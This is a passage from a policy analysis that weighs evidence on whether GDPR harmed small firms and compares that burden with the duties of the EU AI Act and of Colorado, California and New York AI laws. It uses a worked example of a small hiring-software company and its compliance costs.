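The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so their rivals can't have gained many customers. The fall in new apps could matter more, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so added costs discourage good ideas as well as weak ones.

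Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, dispute that GDPR caused the apps to disappear. They point out that Google was purging its store at the time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The number of apps in Google's store fell by more than 116,000 in one day in late March 2018, before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after GDPR, much as it had before.

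Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also show that apps asking for privacy-sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear as apps that didn't, and that the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. But a purge of outdated apps and apps without privacy policies would produce the same pattern. There is also no clean comparison group. In the year after GDPR, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% in each of six distant countries, including India and Japan. GDPR does apply to foreign apps with European users, but it would be odd if it had affected Indian and Japanese developers about as much as European ones.

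The evidence on new apps is better, because new arrivals also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the decline had started in 2017. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is plausible but hard to separate from a general slowdown in the app business. GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, as the German survey suggests, but the figures are too uncertain to support the claim that "GDPR killed a third of all apps".

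Little-used apps may also belong to large companies, which can own dozens of them, and neither side of this dispute sorted developers by size.

Janßen and colleagues also estimate that, in the long run, the fall in new apps would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. That estimate doesn't fully count what people gained in privacy. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier decline. This is a small improvement, but the share is a crude measure of privacy because it doesn't show what the apps did with the data or whether users could get it deleted.

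### Did the large firms gain?

The best evidence that incumbents gained concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and social media buttons. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal analysis, gives one reason to expect such gains. GDPR favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that receive people's data from other companies' websites. Google and Facebook have billions of direct users, while most of their small advertising competitors have none.

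Johnson and colleagues repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers on average. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than big ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6% higher than before GDPR, down from a peak of 25%.

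The rebound may not mean that the effect was temporary. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so a return to the May 2018 level may still be below what the market would have reached without GDPR. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that nobody was enforcing the law. In that case, stricter enforcement could bring the effect back.

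*European privacy law and global markets for data* reports a similar result from more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. Most suppliers lost market share after GDPR, while Google, already the leader, gained significantly. Even websites aimed at people outside the EU cut their links to suppliers.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers because these offered a better product or seemed legally safer. This mechanism differs somewhat from the one in the officials' argument, since a small supplier could lose business this way even if it had easily paid all its compliance costs. Exempting small firms from paperwork would do little to help such a supplier, because its customers would still worry about their own liability.

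*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and treats it as established that GDPR produced concentration and benefited large firms. That claim is too strong beyond web technology. Johnson and colleagues measured which suppliers websites used but had no data on prices, so they can't say whether Google earned more as a result. Many businesses that GDPR covers, such as restaurants and manufacturers, don't compete with Google, so a shift in the market for tracking tools is weak evidence about whether large firms gained on small ones in those industries. The effect was limited even within the internet. Johnson and colleagues cite a study by Zhuo and colleagues that found no effect of GDPR on connections between networks, and explain that tracking tools carry only a modest share of internet traffic.

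None of this research examines AI companies separately, and almost all of the data comes from before the pandemic. Even Demirer and colleagues, who revised their paper in February 2026, end their main comparison in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Their most relevant result for AI is that GDPR raised the cost of data most for software firms, by 28%. An AI startup that trains its own models on personal data probably depends on data more than the average software firm did in 2020, while one that pays to use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on it less.

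## Would AI laws burden small firms the way GDPR does?

AI laws would burden most small firms far less than GDPR does, because most AI rules don't apply to them. GDPR covers almost any business with customers or staff. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and on companies that build general-purpose models. The comparison with GDPR is much more accurate for a small firm whose only product is high-risk, since that firm must comply with both laws.

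### What each law covers

| Law | What triggers its duties | Relief for small firms | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Handling personal data | Narrow exemption from keeping records | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | National data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act | Mainly high-risk uses and general-purpose models | Simpler paperwork, priority in test schemes, lower fines | For most breaches, €15 million or 3% of turnover; small firms face the lower of the two | National authorities, and the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
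| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | None based on size | $20,000 per violation | State attorney general |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Most duties start at $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Same computing threshold as California | Applies only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general |

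The EU AI Act sets much lower maximum fines for small firms than GDPR does. For a company with a turnover of €3 million, GDPR's ceiling is €20 million, while the AI Act's ceiling for most breaches is 3% of turnover, or €90,000. Vance's warning about "massive fines" is therefore a much weaker argument against the AI Act than against GDPR.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Both make the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature first defined those developers by how much they spent on training, but later amended the definition to match California's. These laws burden incumbents but not their small rivals, which is the reverse of what the GDPR argument predicts.

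Colorado's law is the closest of the three to GDPR, but the version that officials attacked in 2025 never took effect. President Trump singled it out in an executive order that December. A federal court temporarily blocked it on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The old law required companies to take steps against discrimination by algorithms. The new one, which applies from 1 January 2027, mostly requires notices, records and an opportunity for human review.

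The old law also excused companies with fewer than 50 staff from some of its heaviest duties when they used AI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the new law drops those duties for everyone and has no exemption based on size.

Colorado's fines could be high because the state counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify 500 rejected applicants could owe $10 million. But enforcement will probably be light at first. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a firm 60 days to fix a violation, unless it can't be fixed or the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, whereas people can claim damages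 under GDPR.

### A 20-person company that screens job applicants

Suppose a company with 20 staff and a turnover of €3 million sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It built the tool on a language model it rents from a much larger firm, and it has customers in Europe and across the United States.

Under GDPR, the employers who buy the tool are mainly responsible for the applicants' data, and the company handles the data on their behalf. The company must have a contract with each employer, keep records of its processing, maintain adequate security and tell the employer about any breach. GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily, so the restriction may cover a ranking tool.

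The EU AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. The company counts as its provider because it sells the tool under its own name, even though another firm made the model. It must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, design the tool so a person can oversee it, and run a quality management system. The company then does its own certification of the tool. Among the high-risk uses the law lists, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

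None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The amendment favours established vendors in one way. A tool on sale before that date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A startup that launches a rival in 2028 has to meet them from the first day. Hiring software changes often, so the advantage may not last long.

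In Colorado the company is a "developer" and has a shorter list of duties. It must give each employer instructions for human review and a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. It must also tell employers about important updates and keep records for three years. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

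The firm that supplies the model may have no duties under Colorado's law, which exempts a component's maker if it doesn't know that someone has built its product into such a tool. The 20-person company could then have to describe training data it has never seen, though the law requires this only "to the extent known". SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to the company.

### What would compliance cost?

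According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates that compliance would cost €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. For one system, that would be about 0.8% to 1.3% of the example company's turnover. This is the kind of fixed compliance cost the officials have in mind.

In an earlier study for the Commission's impact assessment, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated a similar cost of about €29,300 a year per system, assuming the firm had done none of the required work before. The Commission used the study but gave legislators a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

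The quality management system could cost far more than any of this. Renda and colleagues estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and another €71,400 a year to maintain. For the example company, the set-up alone would be 6% to 11% of a year's turnover. Mueller (2021), of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used these figures to warn that a business with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. That is close to a worst case, because a firm that already has a quality system would only need to extend it.

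All the 2021 estimates predate the final law and the technical standards that will settle what firms have to do. They also predate the July 2026 amendment, which lets every small and medium-sized firm use a simplified quality system. Previously only firms with fewer than ten staff could, which would have excluded the example company. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the simplified system's cost, although that cost could matter more to a company like this than any other figure here.

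The cost to businesses of Colorado's draft rules is even less certain. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of that cost.

### How strong is the likeness?

The officials' comparison with GDPR is strongest on vagueness. Colorado's law depends on whether software "materially influences" a decision. The attorney general's October 2026 draft rules presume that it does if the decision-maker looked at the software's output and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this would apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. The criticism is fair, but the draft lets an employer rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

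The draft also requires employers to name the sources of an applicant's data and presumes that they know where their vendors got it. Crenshaw calls this "operationally infeasible" for companies with many vendors. An employer could comply by demanding the information from its vendors, but a vendor with 20 staff would then have to assign someone to provide it. Consumer groups led by EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked Colorado for stronger rules, so the final version may not be less burdensome.

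Large customers can pass costs down in Europe too. According to Mills, companies that use high-risk AI can't transfer their compliance risk to the vendor, so they have reason to question vendors closely and choose ones that look safe. Employers might therefore avoid small AI vendors, even if the law exempted those vendors, much as websites dropped small tracking suppliers after GDPR. Colorado limits one way of passing costs down by voiding contract clauses that would make a vendor pay for a large employer's own discrimination.

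AI laws also overlap with GDPR, which can leave a European AI startup with two sets of paperwork for the same test. A company that wants to test whether its tool discriminates by ethnicity may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which GDPR protects especially strictly. The European Union's July amendment allows more companies to use such data for these tests, but they must first establish that other data won't work and then explain why in their GDPR records.

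Most small firms, however, will never sell a high-risk system. A 20-person company that uses AI to write marketing copy or organise invoices has few obligations under the EU AI Act and none under the three state laws, but it still has to comply with GDPR if it has European customers. The officials usually speak of "small firms" in general, and for that group the burden of AI laws does not closely resemble the burden of GDPR.

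Europe also lets small firms test products under a regulator's supervision in "regulatory sandboxes", though these may help less than they seem to. The July amendment provides for an EU-wide sandbox that gives smaller firms priority, but only for systems that the AI Office supervises. Those are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, or that belong to very large online platforms. The example company rents its model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

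### Too heavy or too different?

Officials often conflate two complaints about AI rules, that they are too burdensome and that they differ between states. Legislators can address the first by reducing a law's requirements, but addressing the second takes a single law for all states, which might be more burdensome than the laws it replaces.

The patchwork is a problem for the example company. California's rules on automated decisions, which are separate from SB 53, also start on 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses that have about $28 million or more in revenue, hold data on at least 100,000 people or households, or make most of their money from selling or sharing data. The company might not be covered, but its larger customers would be.

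In Zweifel-Keegan's comparison, California covers software that substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado covers software that only assists a decision, if it materially influences the result. An employer whose trained recruiters properly review every ranked application and can overrule the tool probably falls under Colorado's rules but not California's. If both apply, California requires a detailed notice before the employer uses the tool, while Colorado requires a short notice first and the details after a rejection. Illinois has had its own law on AI in employment since January 2026.

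None of these laws is as demanding as the EU AI Act, but the company has to follow all of them and work out which customers need which documents. If thirty more states passed laws as light as Colorado's, each with its own definitions, together they could burden the company more than one fairly strict federal law would.

GDPR is a poor example of a legal patchwork because the EU adopted it to fix one. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into national law in its own way. National regulators still apply GDPR inconsistently, as Draghi complained. But an official who mainly objects to a patchwork should approve of having a single law across member states, whatever he thinks of GDPR's contents.

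### What Europe has changed since 2025

The EU has accepted part of the US officials' criticism. A Council of the EU document cites Draghi's argument that EU regulation burdens smaller firms proportionally more, and records a target to cut administrative costs by 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since split in two. The part on AI moved quickly because legislators wanted to postpone the high-risk duties that were due to start in August 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July. The changes to GDPR were still not law in early December 2026.

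Besides the delay and the simpler quality systems, the AI part extends existing relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm. The Council of the EU describes these as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They get simpler documentation and milder penalties. The amendment also softens a duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

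A separate bill, still pending in March 2026, would extend some of GDPR's relief for small firms to the same mid-caps (Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)). It would do little for the smallest firms, which already qualify for that relief.

American critics can cite the EU's own July amendment, in which it acknowledges "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". But the EU attributes that burden to late technical standards and slow national authorities, and maintains that the level of protection should stay the same. As well as easing some rules, the amendment bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and gives the AI Office more power.

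European critics are divided. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thought the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), who considers the EU AI Act overregulation, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only bought time. The law firm White & Case largely agrees about the practical effect. Its *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* tells businesses that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required", and that small firms can prove compliance more easily but must still meet many of the same requirements.
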